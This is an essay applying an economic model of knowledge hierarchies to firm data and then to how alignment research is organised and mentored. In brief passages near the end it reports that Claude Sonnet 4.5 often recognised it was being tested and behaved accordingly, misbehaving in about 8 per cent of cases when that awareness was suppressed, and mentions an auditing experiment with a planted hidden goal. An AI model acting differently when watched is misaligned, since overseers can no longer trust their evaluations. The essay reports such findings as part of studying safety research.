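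| Generation | Leading firm | Its share of sales | Its share of the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | under 1% |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| Step-and-repeat, first generation | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Step-and-repeat, second generation | Nikon | 70% | – |

This fits the idea that a new technology makes old expertise obsolete, but leaders can also lose their position for other reasons, such as not wanting to compete with their own products. Canon kept a fifth of the market in the next generation, so its knowledge still had some value.

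The idea that new organisations start small and flat fits the evidence less well. Canon, Nikon and Perkin-Elmer were established makers of optical equipment when they took the lead, and their engineers already knew about lenses. In the model, a new technology always starts without experts, but these firms could use their own experts from a related field.

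## Do real organisations behave as the model predicts?

Economists have also tested the model on much larger sets of firms. They can rarely see who knows what or who asks whom, so most rely on what employers report to the government, such as job titles, hours and pay. The reliability of these tests therefore depends on how well those records reflect what people know.

### Pay after a firm adds a layer

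The model predicts that employees' pay falls when a firm adds a layer above them, but rises when the firm grows without adding one. Many other theories of growing firms predict rising pay in both cases, so a fall would be hard to reconcile with them.

Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, looked for such a fall among French manufacturers between 2002 and 2007. They started with 553,125 firm-years (one firm in one year) and kept about 450,000 after matching and cleaning. These firms produced 90 per cent of the value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) in French manufacturing.

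The study sorted employees into four layers by official occupation code. Clerks and blue-collar workers make up the bottom layer, and the median firm paid them about €16 an hour. Supervisors got €23, senior staff €38, and owners or directors who draw a wage got €58. These figures don't fit the exact solution to Garicano's model, in which every layer of experts learns the same amount and so earns the same. The figures fit better if experts also have to learn what the layers below them know, or if the experts were more able to begin with.

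In a typical year, 13 per cent of firms added a layer and 14 per cent dropped one. Firms that added a layer increased their value added by about 4 per cent relative to the trend, and had already been growing faster than other firms in the two years before. Average hourly pay in their existing layers fell by about 12 per cent, while in firms that dropped a layer it rose by about as much. The table shows the average change from one year to the next in each layer.

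| Change in the number of layers | Bottom layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to two | −12% | – | – |
| Two to three | −5% | −23% | – |
| Three to four | −2% | −6% | −18% |
| Two to one | +18% | – | – |
| Three to two | +6% | +28% | – |
| Four to three | +1% | +4% | +14% |

Pay changed most in the layer just below the one that the firm added or dropped. The model predicts this too, because a new top manager takes over the rarest problems, which the people just below her used to solve. In firms that grew without adding a layer, pay rose in every layer. A firm with three layers typically raised pay in each layer by about 1.5 per cent when its value added grew by 10 per cent.

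Firms that added a layer hardly changed the pay of people who stayed in the same layer. They promoted or dismissed some of the best-paid people and hired others for less. The new mix of people had less experience but about the same schooling. Firms that grew without adding a layer hired people with more schooling, especially at the bottom. Caliendo and colleagues suggest that schooling teaches people to solve common problems and experience teaches them to solve rare ones.

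### Promotions, job codes and the span

A firm might seem to add a layer when it has only changed a job title, because these data count a layer if anyone worked in it for even an hour. If a firm starts calling its best-paid operator a supervisor, the average pay of its operators falls, and if it changes the title back a year later, the average rises again. That would produce the pattern in the table without any reorganisation.

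To check whether firms had only changed job titles, Caliendo and colleagues looked at the pay of all employees together, including those in the new layer. Pay in the lower part of the distribution fell when firms added a layer. New titles alone would not explain that fall, or why these firms were growing.

Promotion is harder to rule out as an explanation for the drop in pay. Suppose a firm has three supervisors who earn €22, €24 and €32 an hour. If it promotes the highest-paid one to a new layer above the other two, the average for supervisors falls from €26 to €23. Almost any firm that promotes its own people would show this drop, whatever its reasons for adding the layer. Caliendo and colleagues reply that the firm could have replaced her with someone equally experienced and chose not to. But finding such a person may take more than a year, and the study compares each year only with the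 next, so the drop might be temporary.

The number of people in each layer fits the model less well than their pay does. In the model, juniors know less after a firm adds a layer, so they ask more questions and each supervisor can handle fewer of them. But in French firms that went from two layers to three, the number of juniors per supervisor, measured in hours worked, rose by about 19 per cent. It rose less in firms that went from three layers to four.

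Caliendo and colleagues offer several possible reasons. These firms may also have grown in the ordinary way during the same year, which widens the span. Supervisors may take longer to hire than juniors. Or help may have taken less time after the firm reorganised. Any of these could be true, but the span is the closest measure in the data of how often juniors ask for help, and it moved in the opposite direction from the model's prediction.

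Pay is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because it can reflect a strong union, a profitable year or a shortage of welders. The figures on experience aren't an independent check, because the French records don't include experience. Caliendo and colleagues estimated it from each employee's age, occupation, industry and hourly pay, using a separate labour survey. An employee may therefore look inexperienced partly because her pay is low.

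The pay pattern also appears in Sweden and Portugal. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite a replication on Swedish firms, and economists could also measure what firms produced in the Portuguese data.

### Productivity after a firm adds a layer

In the model, a firm that adds a layer should produce more with the same labour and materials, but its sales per unit of input may fall. Its new organisation suits a somewhat larger firm, and each extra unit now costs less to make, so the firm makes more and has to lower its price to sell it.

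Caliendo, Mion and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms*, could separate these two effects because Portuguese manufacturers report both the quantity and the value of what they sell. Using about 10,000 observations from 1995 to 2005, they estimated that adding a layer raises the quantity a firm gets from its inputs by about 6 per cent and lowers the revenue it gets from them by about 3 per cent. Prices fell by about 7 per cent.

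One of their examples is a maker of aluminium cookware that added a layer in 1998, after its workforce had grown by 27 per cent in two years. Between the two years before the change and the two years after it, the firm's quantity-based productivity rose by 17 per cent and its revenue-based productivity fell by 10 per cent.

The 6 per cent figure combines firms that added a layer with firms that dropped one. The separate estimates are about 4 per cent for adding a layer and 5 per cent for dropping one. The method assumes that random shocks to a firm's productivity in one year are unrelated to those two years earlier, and the combined estimate narrowly fails a standard test of this assumption. The smaller estimates pass, so they are probably safer to use.

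Firms may add layers because they have become more productive, rather than the other way round. To address this, the Portuguese study used an outside shock, the European Union's removal of import quotas on textiles when China joined the World Trade Organization. The quotas had protected some products more than others. Firms that lost a layer after their products lost protection produced about 14 per cent less from the same inputs. Their revenue productivity seemed to rise, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. The textile sample has only 554 observations.

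A knitwear maker in this industry shrank from 37 employees in 2004 to 10 in 2005 and dismissed all three of its managers. Over the period when the quotas ended, it sold half as much at a 35 per cent higher price, and its output per unit of input fell by about half. Median pay rose in every remaining layer, by 3 per cent at the bottom and 73 per cent at the top.

The textile test assumes that the end of the quotas affected productivity only by changing the number of layers. That seems doubtful, because a mill that suddenly sells half as much cloth has idle looms, and its productivity would fall even if it kept all its managers. Caliendo and colleagues acknowledge that other investments that firms can make only in large steps, such as a new building, should affect quantities and prices in the same way. Their results therefore support the idea that firms grow in steps and that layers are one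 kind of step. They are weaker evidence that a new layer helps because it holds knowledge that the layers below don't need to have.

### Cheaper information and cheaper communication

The model predicts that juniors will decide more for themselves when learning gets easier, and less when asking for help gets easier. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), using data on about a thousand manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. They combined a survey of how these firms make decisions with commercial data on the software and networks they used.

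Bloom and colleagues looked at two kinds of decision. Headquarters can let plant managers decide on equipment investment, hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. Plant managers can let workers choose their tasks and pace. For each kind, the researchers identified a technology that makes the necessary information easier to find. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gathers a company's data on stock, orders and costs in one place, where plant managers can look things up. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps production workers solve problems at their machines. Data networks, by contrast, mainly make it easier to ask someone else.

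| Technology | What gets cheaper | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Plant managers find information | Plant managers decide more | As predicted |
| CAD/CAM | Workers solve production problems | Workers decide more, and each plant manager can oversee more of them | As predicted |
| Data networks | People ask those above them | Plant managers and workers both decide less | As predicted |

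The model makes no firm prediction about how networks affect the span of control. Easier access to help widened the span slightly with an exponential distribution but could narrow it with other distributions. Bloom and colleagues found no clear effect of networks on the span.

These are mostly correlations. A company that already trusts its plant managers may be more willing to buy software for them. Bloom and colleagues therefore also used two sources of variation that a firm does not choose. One is a firm's distance from the birthplace of SAP, the German company that made the first major ERP system, since new technologies tend to spread outwards from where they began. The other is the cost of telecommunications, which differs between countries because of regulation and matters more in industries that rely heavily on networks. The results became stronger, but firms close to SAP's birthplace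 may delegate more or less than distant ones for reasons unrelated to software. A 2010 draft of the paper presents these results as support for a causal interpretation, while Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe the paper in their survey as making no causal claims.

The survey measured who has the authority to decide, which can differ from who has the knowledge. A plant manager may be allowed to buy a machine but still phone headquarters for advice, or may know which machine to buy but need a signature. In the model, people refer upward only the problems they can't solve, so the survey tests the model only to the extent that firms give people authority over the things they know about.

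The economists Paravisini and Schoar studied a Colombian bank that introduced computerised credit scores. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that managers there then spent more of their time on the hardest decisions. The model predicts this if the scores let staff below the managers deal with the ordinary loan applications. The evidence comes from a single bank, but it shows experts' time moving towards exceptions, which data on job titles and pay cannot show.

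The number of layers alone is less informative. Rajan and Wulf studied 300 large American firms from 1986 to 1998 and found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive and fewer layers separated the chief executive from division heads. In France, the average number of layers fell from 2.60 in 2002 to 2.51 in 2007. Easier access to information could explain both changes, but other economists have attributed the flattening in the United States to stronger competition.

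### Better experts with better juniors

The sorting model that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg developed in 2004 and 2006 predicts that when people differ in skill from the start, the best experts work with the best juniors. It also predicts how pay depends on skill, z, defined as the share of problems a person can solve.

Suppose skill is spread evenly over the population and helping takes little enough time that nobody works alone. The survey then shows that a little more skill raises a junior's pay at the rate

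w′(z) = σ + hz

The term σ is the same for every junior and depends on how scarce skill is. The term hz arises because a more skilled junior also works with a better expert. It shrinks as the helping cost h falls. The next table gives earnings at different skill levels, with each solved problem worth 1.

| Share of problems a person can solve | Earnings, h = 0.5 | Earnings, h = 0.25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
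| 0% | 0.36 | 0.64 | +80% |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.79 | +27% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.91 | +2% |
| 100% | 1.58 | 1.82 | +15% |

Someone who can solve 80 per cent of problems gains almost nothing when the time help takes, h, falls from 0.5 to 0.25. She starts as an expert with about two juniors, but when help is faster, better experts have time to help everyone she used to help, and she becomes a junior herself.

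American wages have followed a similar pattern. From about 1986, the gap between the middle and the bottom of the wage distribution narrowed slightly, while the gap between the top and the middle kept growing. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg attribute this to better communication technology, and other economists attribute it to computers and offshoring, which replaced routine jobs in the middle. Both explanations predict that the middle will lose ground, so we can't tell from the national figures which is right. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this evidence indirect.

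The sorting model also offers an explanation for why studies have often found that inequality among workers rose when poor countries opened to trade. Standard trade theory predicts instead that these countries' plentiful unskilled workers will gain relative to skilled ones. In a version of the model by Pol Antràs and co-authors, opening up lets people in the poor country join teams led by experts abroad. The most skilled juniors work with the best of these experts, so pay differences among juniors widen. Here, too, the model fits a broad pattern that could have several causes.

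Law firms allow a closer test, since partners and associates form two clear layers. Garicano and Thomas Hubbard used the 1992 American economic census, which had a special questionnaire for the legal industry. According to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey, which summarises the results, lawyers of the same rank earned more in offices with more associates per partner, and associates earned more where partners earned more. Independent lawyers, who correspond to people working alone in the sorting model, earned more than associates in large firms and less than partners. In very large cities, however, associates sometimes earned more than independent lawyers. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg suggest that large firms there may have more than two layers, with some associates in the middle.

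Garicano and Hubbard also found more associates per partner in larger markets. This fits the idea that an expert can run a large team only if enough questions in her field come up. A partner in a small town may have to spend part of her week on work an associate could do.

These findings match the sorting model's predictions, but the census did not measure lawyers' ability. Local demand could also explain why associates and partners earn more in the same offices. An office in a city with a building boom could charge more and pay both groups more, even if its lawyers were no better than those elsewhere. Data on associates' law-school grades, or on their earnings after moving to another city, would help distinguish the two explanations.

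Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also cite studies of Sweden, the United States and one large European firm, which found that managers with more subordinates earn more. This is weak evidence for the model, since most theories of management predict the same thing.

### Knowledge or supervision?

Monitoring theories like Calvo and Wellisz's, in which supervisors check that people work, also make predictions about pay. Suppose slacking off for a day is worth €5 to a worker, and his supervisor can check one worker a day. If he loses a bonus when caught, the bonus has to be at least €50 to deter him in a team of ten, but only €25 in a team of five. A firm that hires more supervisors can therefore pay its workers less.

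This could explain why pay fell in French firms that added a layer, but only if their teams became smaller. Teams at the bottom actually became larger. The model of knowledge hierarchies has the same problem, since it also predicts smaller teams at the bottom.

The two theories differ over who ends up in the lower layers. If a firm only needed smaller bonuses to keep people working, it could pay the same people less. French firms kept the pay of employees who stayed about the same and hired people with less experience, which fits the knowledge explanation better. But employers in France can rarely cut an existing employee's pay, so a firm that wanted to save on bonuses would also have to do so through new hires, who tend to be younger and less experienced.

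The law firm results also fit both theories. A partner with many associates has less time to watch each one, so a monitoring theory would predict higher pay for associates in such offices. In the sorting model, those associates earn more because they are more able.

Bloom and colleagues' study of technology best distinguishes the knowledge hierarchy model from a monitoring theory. Plants with ERP software left more decisions to plant managers, which a monitoring theory could explain because the software lets headquarters see more of what those managers do. But networks should also make monitoring easier, yet plants with better networks left fewer decisions to workers and plant managers. A monitoring theory would need a different reason for each result, whereas the knowledge hierarchy model predicts both from how easy it is to learn and to ask others. Bloom and colleagues do not claim to have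 ruled out explanations based on incentives, automation or coordination.

Both explanations can be true of the same firm. A foreman who helps with a shaking lathe can see whether the worker at the next one is idle. A firm might hire him for both reasons, and its payroll would not show how he divides his time.

### Measuring the questions themselves

The main quantities in the model are how many problems juniors pass up, how long each takes the expert and how often she knows the answer. The large data sets from France, Portugal and American law offices contain none of these. The Colombian bank study comes closer, since it looked at how managers spent their time, and the call-centre experiment by Sandvik and colleagues recorded some of the advice agents gave one another. A fuller test would follow each problem from the junior who first met it to the person who solved it or dropped it. IT help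 desks keep such records when they pass a request from one tier of staff to the next, and so do hospitals when a doctor refers a patient to a specialist.

With such records, a researcher could calculate p, q and h for each team and compare the predicted span with the actual one. Suppose that the juniors on a help desk solve 70 per cent of requests themselves and pass the rest to experts, who spend half as long on each request as a junior does. Each expert should then have at most about 6.7 juniors. If the desk has four per expert, either the experts have idle time or other work, or the model leaves out something important, such as the need to keep waits short.

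None of the studies described here covers research work, and their methods would be harder to use there. Portuguese firms could count pullovers and saucepans, but a research group has no comparable unit of output. Pay in research often follows fixed scales, so it may be an even weaker guide to what people know than factory pay is.

The French and Portuguese studies show what happens when a manufacturer adds a layer. They don't compare firms by how predictable their work is, so they don't test whether firms with mostly unfamiliar problems have fewer juniors per expert, or whether their juniors know less. Those predictions matter most for a field where few problems repeat.

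## Are most problems in alignment research exceptions?

Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic. If they are right, newcomers have few common problems to learn, and they can't rely on anyone above them to solve the rarer ones. The word comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes how a field matures once its members share a paradigm, an achievement that shows them which problems to work on, which methods to use and what a good answer looks like. Most of them then do "normal science", which Kuhn compared to solving puzzles. Puzzles have solutions, and students learn to find them by practising on puzzles that others have solved. Before the first paradigm, rival schools disagree about the foundations, and each author has to start from the beginning. One of Kuhn's examples is the study of light before Newton.

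Normal science suits a knowledge hierarchy. Past puzzles show which problems come up often enough for juniors to learn, and the experts are the people who can solve the rest. A field without a paradigm has no record of past puzzles to learn from, and its experts disagree about what its basic tools are for.

The research group Dovetail works on agent foundations, the attempt to define precisely what it means for something to have goals or beliefs. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, the group explains that alignment researchers roughly agree on which phenomena they want to understand but have no agreed set of concepts, theories or methods. The field's boundaries are also disputed. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), most AI safety researchers would probably accept that their subject covers any harm from AI, but in practice they often treat work on some of those harms as marginal.

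Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) goes further in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He assumes that aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) is probably harder than anything humanity has done, and that nobody is close to knowing how to look for a solution. He has worked on the problem for about a decade.

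### Researchers who do not stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". Each works from her own picture of the problem, so another researcher can't easily take over part of her work. If a solution would take one person 20 years, ten people who can divide the work need two years. If they can't use each other's results, they still need 20 years, though it is more likely that one of them started in the right direction.

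Benson-Tilsen similarly complains that few people study the important questions, and that when they share what they have learned, others do not build on it. An expert's answers are then less useful than they are in a machine shop, because a junior with a different picture of the problem has no use for them.

Researchers seem to build on each other's methods more easily than on each other's views of the whole problem. One example is steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. In 2025, a team at Anthropic used steering to correct a safety test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which tries to explain what happens inside models, then took that work as an example to follow.

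In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to explain why so much research in the field avoids the hard questions. He compared the field to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his account, newcomers try the hard problems, can't find a way to start, and move to easier ones, where they can publish and get funding. As a result, most people who stay in the field work on easier problems, and they train the next newcomers. Wentworth proposed recruiting people with about as much technical training as a postdoctoral physicist, because they know more tools from other fields that might help them start on the hard problems.

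In Garicano's model, juniors draw their problems at random. If Wentworth is right, alignment researchers choose problems partly because they can solve them. A high junior solve rate, p, would then reflect what people have chosen to work on and would be weak evidence of how hard the important problems are.

### Whose answers to rely on

Benson-Tilsen advises newcomers to defer to others as little as possible. He thinks they already defer without noticing, especially on the background assumptions that determine which problems they look at, and that people can work for years without examining these assumptions. He recommends that they study what others have learned but keep doubting it. He thinks mentors should give abstract advice, as a climbing coach might suggest trying a wider range of moves instead of saying where to put a foot. He gives no evidence for these views and says he does not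 know whether his own mentoring worked.

*Tools for deferring gracefully* points out that nobody can personally look into every important question. But when many people rely on the same few judgements, they make the same mistakes, and an open question can look settled.

Suppose five juniors each choose an approach to an open problem. If they choose independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of picking one that works, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds. If they all follow an expert who is right 30 per cent of the time, the chance is only 30 per cent. The juniors should therefore choose independently if one person on the right approach is enough. If the approach needs several people, they should follow the expert, because on average 1.5 of them will then work on something useful instead of 0.5.

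The argument against deferring to experts is about which problems and approaches to choose. It has little force when a junior researcher wants to know why her training run crashed, because the expert probably knows and she can check the answer within the hour.

### The case that much of the work is standard

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is much more optimistic. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists areas where researchers can now measure progress. For models already in use, his team relies on automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get the model to misbehave and another rates the result. By this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. Simple additions to the training data almost eliminated some kinds of bad behaviour that had worried him earlier that year. He says an internal memo he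 wrote about those worries "didn't age well".

Others at the laboratories see the same improvement but do not think the problem is solved. An Anthropic researcher writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models seem pretty well aligned. According to the blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

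Interpretability has standard methods too. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, chose to test an automated reviewer on interpretability research partly because the field's methods follow relatively standardised patterns.

Leike and Benson-Tilsen disagree more about the purpose of this work than about the work itself. In the discussion under his post, Benson-Tilsen says that some current research is good and useful, but that it hardly counts as work on aligning AGI. He compares aligning AGI to getting to the moon from ancient Greece, with most current work being like making better sketches of the moon and interpretability like learning to grind lenses. Leike expects today's methods to lead step by step to AI systems that can do alignment research themselves. But he also says that these methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model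 produces, and that nobody has solved what to do when they can't.

### Open questions made of routine steps

Whether most problems are exceptions depends on what counts as one problem. Suppose a junior wants to know whether a model behaves worse when its prompt suggests that nobody is watching. No one has the answer, so the project as a whole is an exception. But most of the work is steps like writing prompts, running the models, cleaning the data and reproducing an earlier result for comparison. If the project has 20 steps and she has an 85 per cent chance of managing each one alone, she will solve 85 per cent of the steps on average, but her chance of finishing the whole project without help is 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent.

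Both figures describe the same person, but the helping cost, h, has to use the same unit as p. Suppose each step takes her two days, or 16 hours, and each question takes the expert four hours. Then h is 0.25 per step and, since a project produces three questions on average, about 0.04 per project. Either way, the expert can help about 27 such juniors. Combining the solve rate for projects with the helping cost for steps would wrongly give a span of about four, and the reverse would give about 170.

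The steps also differ in value. In Garicano's model, each solved problem is worth the same on its own, but in research, clean data is worth nothing if the junior has asked a meaningless question. Suppose three of the 20 steps are open decisions, such as how to tell whether a model thinks it is being watched, and the project fails if any of them is wrong. An expert who gets each decision right 60 per cent of the time gets all three right in 22 per cent of projects, and one who gets each right 90 per cent of the time does so in 73 per cent. So even when nearly all steps are routine, most of the value can depend on the expert's answer rate, q.

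Researchers' accounts suggest routine steps take most of the time. Adam Shimi and his colleagues at the company Conjecture interviewed a handful of alignment researchers, several of them theorists, about what made their work slow. The researchers mentioned running experiments most often, followed by formalising intuitions, combining separate insights and proving theorems. Leike says his team spends only a very small part of its alignment research time on decisions based on research taste. Neither account includes measurements. Decisions that take little time can also matter a lot, because one that takes an hour can determine whether the next two months of work are useful.

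In some projects, the open question comes first and the routine steps appear only later. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends a time limit for this exploratory work, ideally two weeks. Researchers should then find a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and use it to test what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they should move on. The limit is a rule of thumb, since nobody knows how long a good idea in interpretability needs.

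### How often do the experts know?

Disagreement limits how high q can be. If experts split evenly between two incompatible answers, at most half of them can be right, and they may all be wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. But many of the respondents knew little about alignment, and only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

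People who know the field well also disagree. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. That is hard to reconcile with Benson-Tilsen's view that technical alignment is so difficult that making humans more intelligent would be a better investment. So on the largest questions, the answer a junior researcher gets depends heavily on which senior researcher she asks.

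On smaller questions, the best evidence comes from interpretability. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many parts in the hope that people can understand each one. The researchers expected classifiers built on these parts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but the classifiers generally did not. The team has since given the tools lower priority, although it still finds them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model. It also no longer treats complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

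A dropped research programme shows that experts were wrong about what would work, but also that they could find this out, in this case within about two years. The researchers write that they would have learned faster by using proxy tasks from the start. Such failures are probably more common than published cases suggest, since researchers who drop an idea rarely publish an explanation.

Different researchers can also get different answers from the same tool. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied circuit discovery, which looks for the small part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. The behaviour was a simple one, working out who receives something in a sentence, and the model was GPT-2 small, which is old and tiny. Mahale ran the analysis with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. Each circuit was then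 translated into a standard statement about how the model does the task. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of the analyses, was that the model does the task in its early layers, and the next most common was that it does so in its late layers.

If only one of these statements is right, at most 41 per cent of the analyses found it. An expert might do better because she would choose her settings with care. Two analyses also disagreed less often, 27 per cent of the time, when their circuits were the same size and their statements mentioned only the layers. The study covers one model, one task and one method, so it cannot give an answer rate for interpretability as a whole. But Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also warn that unstable results may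 give people unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 researchers which areas of AI safety and security would make significant progress with another $10 million over two years. Respondents were most optimistic about practical work such as testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring AI agents. They rated some work on understanding models deeply as very important but not tractable with that much funding. All but one could name at least one area that was both important and tractable. Only a tenth of the people invited took part, and many areas had three or four raters, who were often judging their own specialty.

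The most direct way to measure q is to ask questions whose answers somebody already knows. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it without being told what it was. A laboratory could record how often experts find the goal after juniors have failed. This would give a real answer rate, but only for goals that people had planted.

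### Checking the answers

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment research is hard to check because researchers often need to show that something will not happen. To be 95 per cent sure that a model misbehaves in fewer than one case in a thousand, a researcher needs to run about 3,000 tests and see no misbehaviour. Even then, the result applies only to cases like the ones she tested.

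A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. The team that used steering found that the model often realised it was in a test and behaved accordingly. When they partly suppressed this awareness, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. This is also a good example of a knowledge hierarchy, since people with unusual skills solved a problem that the usual tests had missed. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that a simple method did better than more complex ones.

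Few researchers seem to check one another's work. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication or an outside audit of its main claim. He coded the papers alone. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length.

Bai and colleagues measured how long it takes to check interpretability research. They collected 30 pieces, ten by people and 20 by AI agents, and had experts rerun the code, compare the results with the claims and try the findings in new settings. This took 2.2 hours per piece on average. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure, mostly because of mundane problems such as missing software or model-loading errors. In one case, the reported score was 0.66 and the rerun gave 0.72, because the original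 had used only some of the examples. The experts found 87 problems and an automated reviewer found 51 more, so the experts missed over a third of the total. The experts were Bai and colleagues themselves, who also judged how good the automated reviews were.

Whole replications may be suitable work for juniors. For *Mechanist* (2026), researchers gave AI systems only the main claim of each of 16 interpretability papers, and the systems had to test it with their own experiments. The claim can be new to whoever tests it, but the task has a clear beginning and end.

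### Estimates for three strands

The next table gives one estimate per quantity for each of three strands of alignment research. The unit is a step of work that takes a junior about two days. All the numbers are judgements, and the studies above only narrow the range of plausible values. As before, k is the expert time needed to check one solution.

| | Experiments on trained models | Interpretability | Conceptual and mathematical work |
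|---|---|---|---|
| Junior solve rate p | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Answer rate q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Helping cost h | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Checking time k | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For experiments on trained models, the evidence is mostly Leike's account of his own team. Much of the work follows standard procedures, and the team often knew how to fix the bad behaviour it found. But it spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where no clear score separates good answers from bad ones. The team made little progress on these and doesn't know why. The estimate of 0.6 assumes that most questions from juniors are of the easier kind.

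In interpretability, the frequent failures that Bai and colleagues found suggest that even standard steps often go wrong. An expert can probably fix a missing software package, but Mahale's results and the history of sparse autoencoders suggest that she has much more trouble working out what a result means. An answer rate of 0.4 combines both kinds of problem. The checking time is a little above the 2.2 hours (0.14 of a two-day step) that Bai and colleagues measured, because their experts missed so much.

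The numbers for conceptual work are based almost entirely on judgement. A typical step might be to turn an intuition about goals into a definition that survives criticism. Few people can do this, and the value of a definition may not become clear for years. Help also saves less time than it does in experimental work, where an expert can tell a junior which comparison to add and the junior then spends two days running it. Finding a definition is most of the work, so little remains for the junior to do, which is why h is so high.

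An expert may need less time to criticize a proposal than to solve the problem, though. Benson-Tilsen recommends that beginners repeatedly propose a way to build safe AGI and then try to find out why it can't work. If juniors mainly need someone to point out the flaw in a proposal, h could be 0.3 or less.

### Where helping pays

The earlier break-even condition gives the lowest answer rate at which an expert solves more problems by helping than by working on her own. It has to change slightly if she also checks everything her juniors solve. She then spends h(1 − p) + kp on each problem a junior takes on, and in return adds (1 − p)q solved problems. If the juniors' solutions are right anyway, helping is the better use of her time when

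(1 − p)q / (h(1 − p) + kp) > p + (1 − p)q

| | Break-even q, no checking | Break-even q, expert checks everything | Estimated q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on trained models | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Interpretability | 18% | 33% | 40% |
| Conceptual and mathematical work | 19% | 24% | 10% |

A hierarchy is worthwhile for experiments on trained models even if q is much lower than estimated. For interpretability, it depends on how much checking the work needs. Without checking, an expert who can answer 40 per cent of questions should clearly help. If she checks everything, helping leads to only slightly more solved problems than working alone, 0.8 against 0.7. She would do better alone if q were 30 per cent, or if checking took 0.3 of a step instead of 0.2. But if nobody can rely on unchecked results, checking adds value of its own, and the case for helping is stronger than the table shows.

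In conceptual work, an expert solves an estimated 0.19 problems by working alone and 0.14 by helping. With an answer rate this low, helping solves more only if h is below about 0.53. The estimate of h is 0.7, but it is uncertain enough that the true value could easily be below that threshold.

Juniors doing conceptual research may still be worth funding. At these rates, an expert can help 1.6 juniors, and the team solves 0.30 problems in the time a junior spends on one. The same people working alone solve 0.35. A funder who values such solutions highly enough should therefore pay newcomers to work independently, which agrees with Benson-Tilsen's advice that newcomers find their own way. The calculation ignores anything the juniors would learn from the expert. If the expert's help raised their solve rate from 0.1 to 0.2 for years afterwards, teaching them would quickly make up for the lost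 0.05.

Someone who accepts Wentworth's argument would question the first column most. It describes the experiments people do now, which he thinks they choose partly because they are feasible. For the questions he considers important, even in experimental work, the values might be closer to p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and h = 0.5. The break-even answer rate would then be 17 per cent without any checking, and the expert should work alone. Leike would reply that the present work is a route to the harder questions. Data on how quickly researchers solve today's problems can't settle this, because Wentworth and Leike disagree about whether those problems resemble the later ones.

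## How many juniors can an alignment researcher guide?

An expert who finds helping worthwhile still has to decide how many juniors to take on. The span formula used so far assumes that she answers questions all day. Most senior alignment researchers also have projects of their own. If the expert gives only a share T of her working time to helping, her span is

n = T / (h(1 − p))

Suppose a mentor sets aside eight hours of her 40-hour week for juniors, so T is 0.2. Each junior also works 40 hours a week and needs two hours of the mentor's time, so h(1 − p), the share of a full-time expert that one junior takes up, is 2/40, or 0.05. She can guide 0.2/0.05 = 4 juniors.

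A researcher could spend the same two hours on a junior who is stuck on everything but needs only quick answers, or on one who is stuck half the time and needs longer answers.

| Helping cost h | Problems juniors pass up | Mentor's hours per junior each week | Juniors, mentor with 8 hours | Juniors, full-time adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 2 | 4 | 20 |
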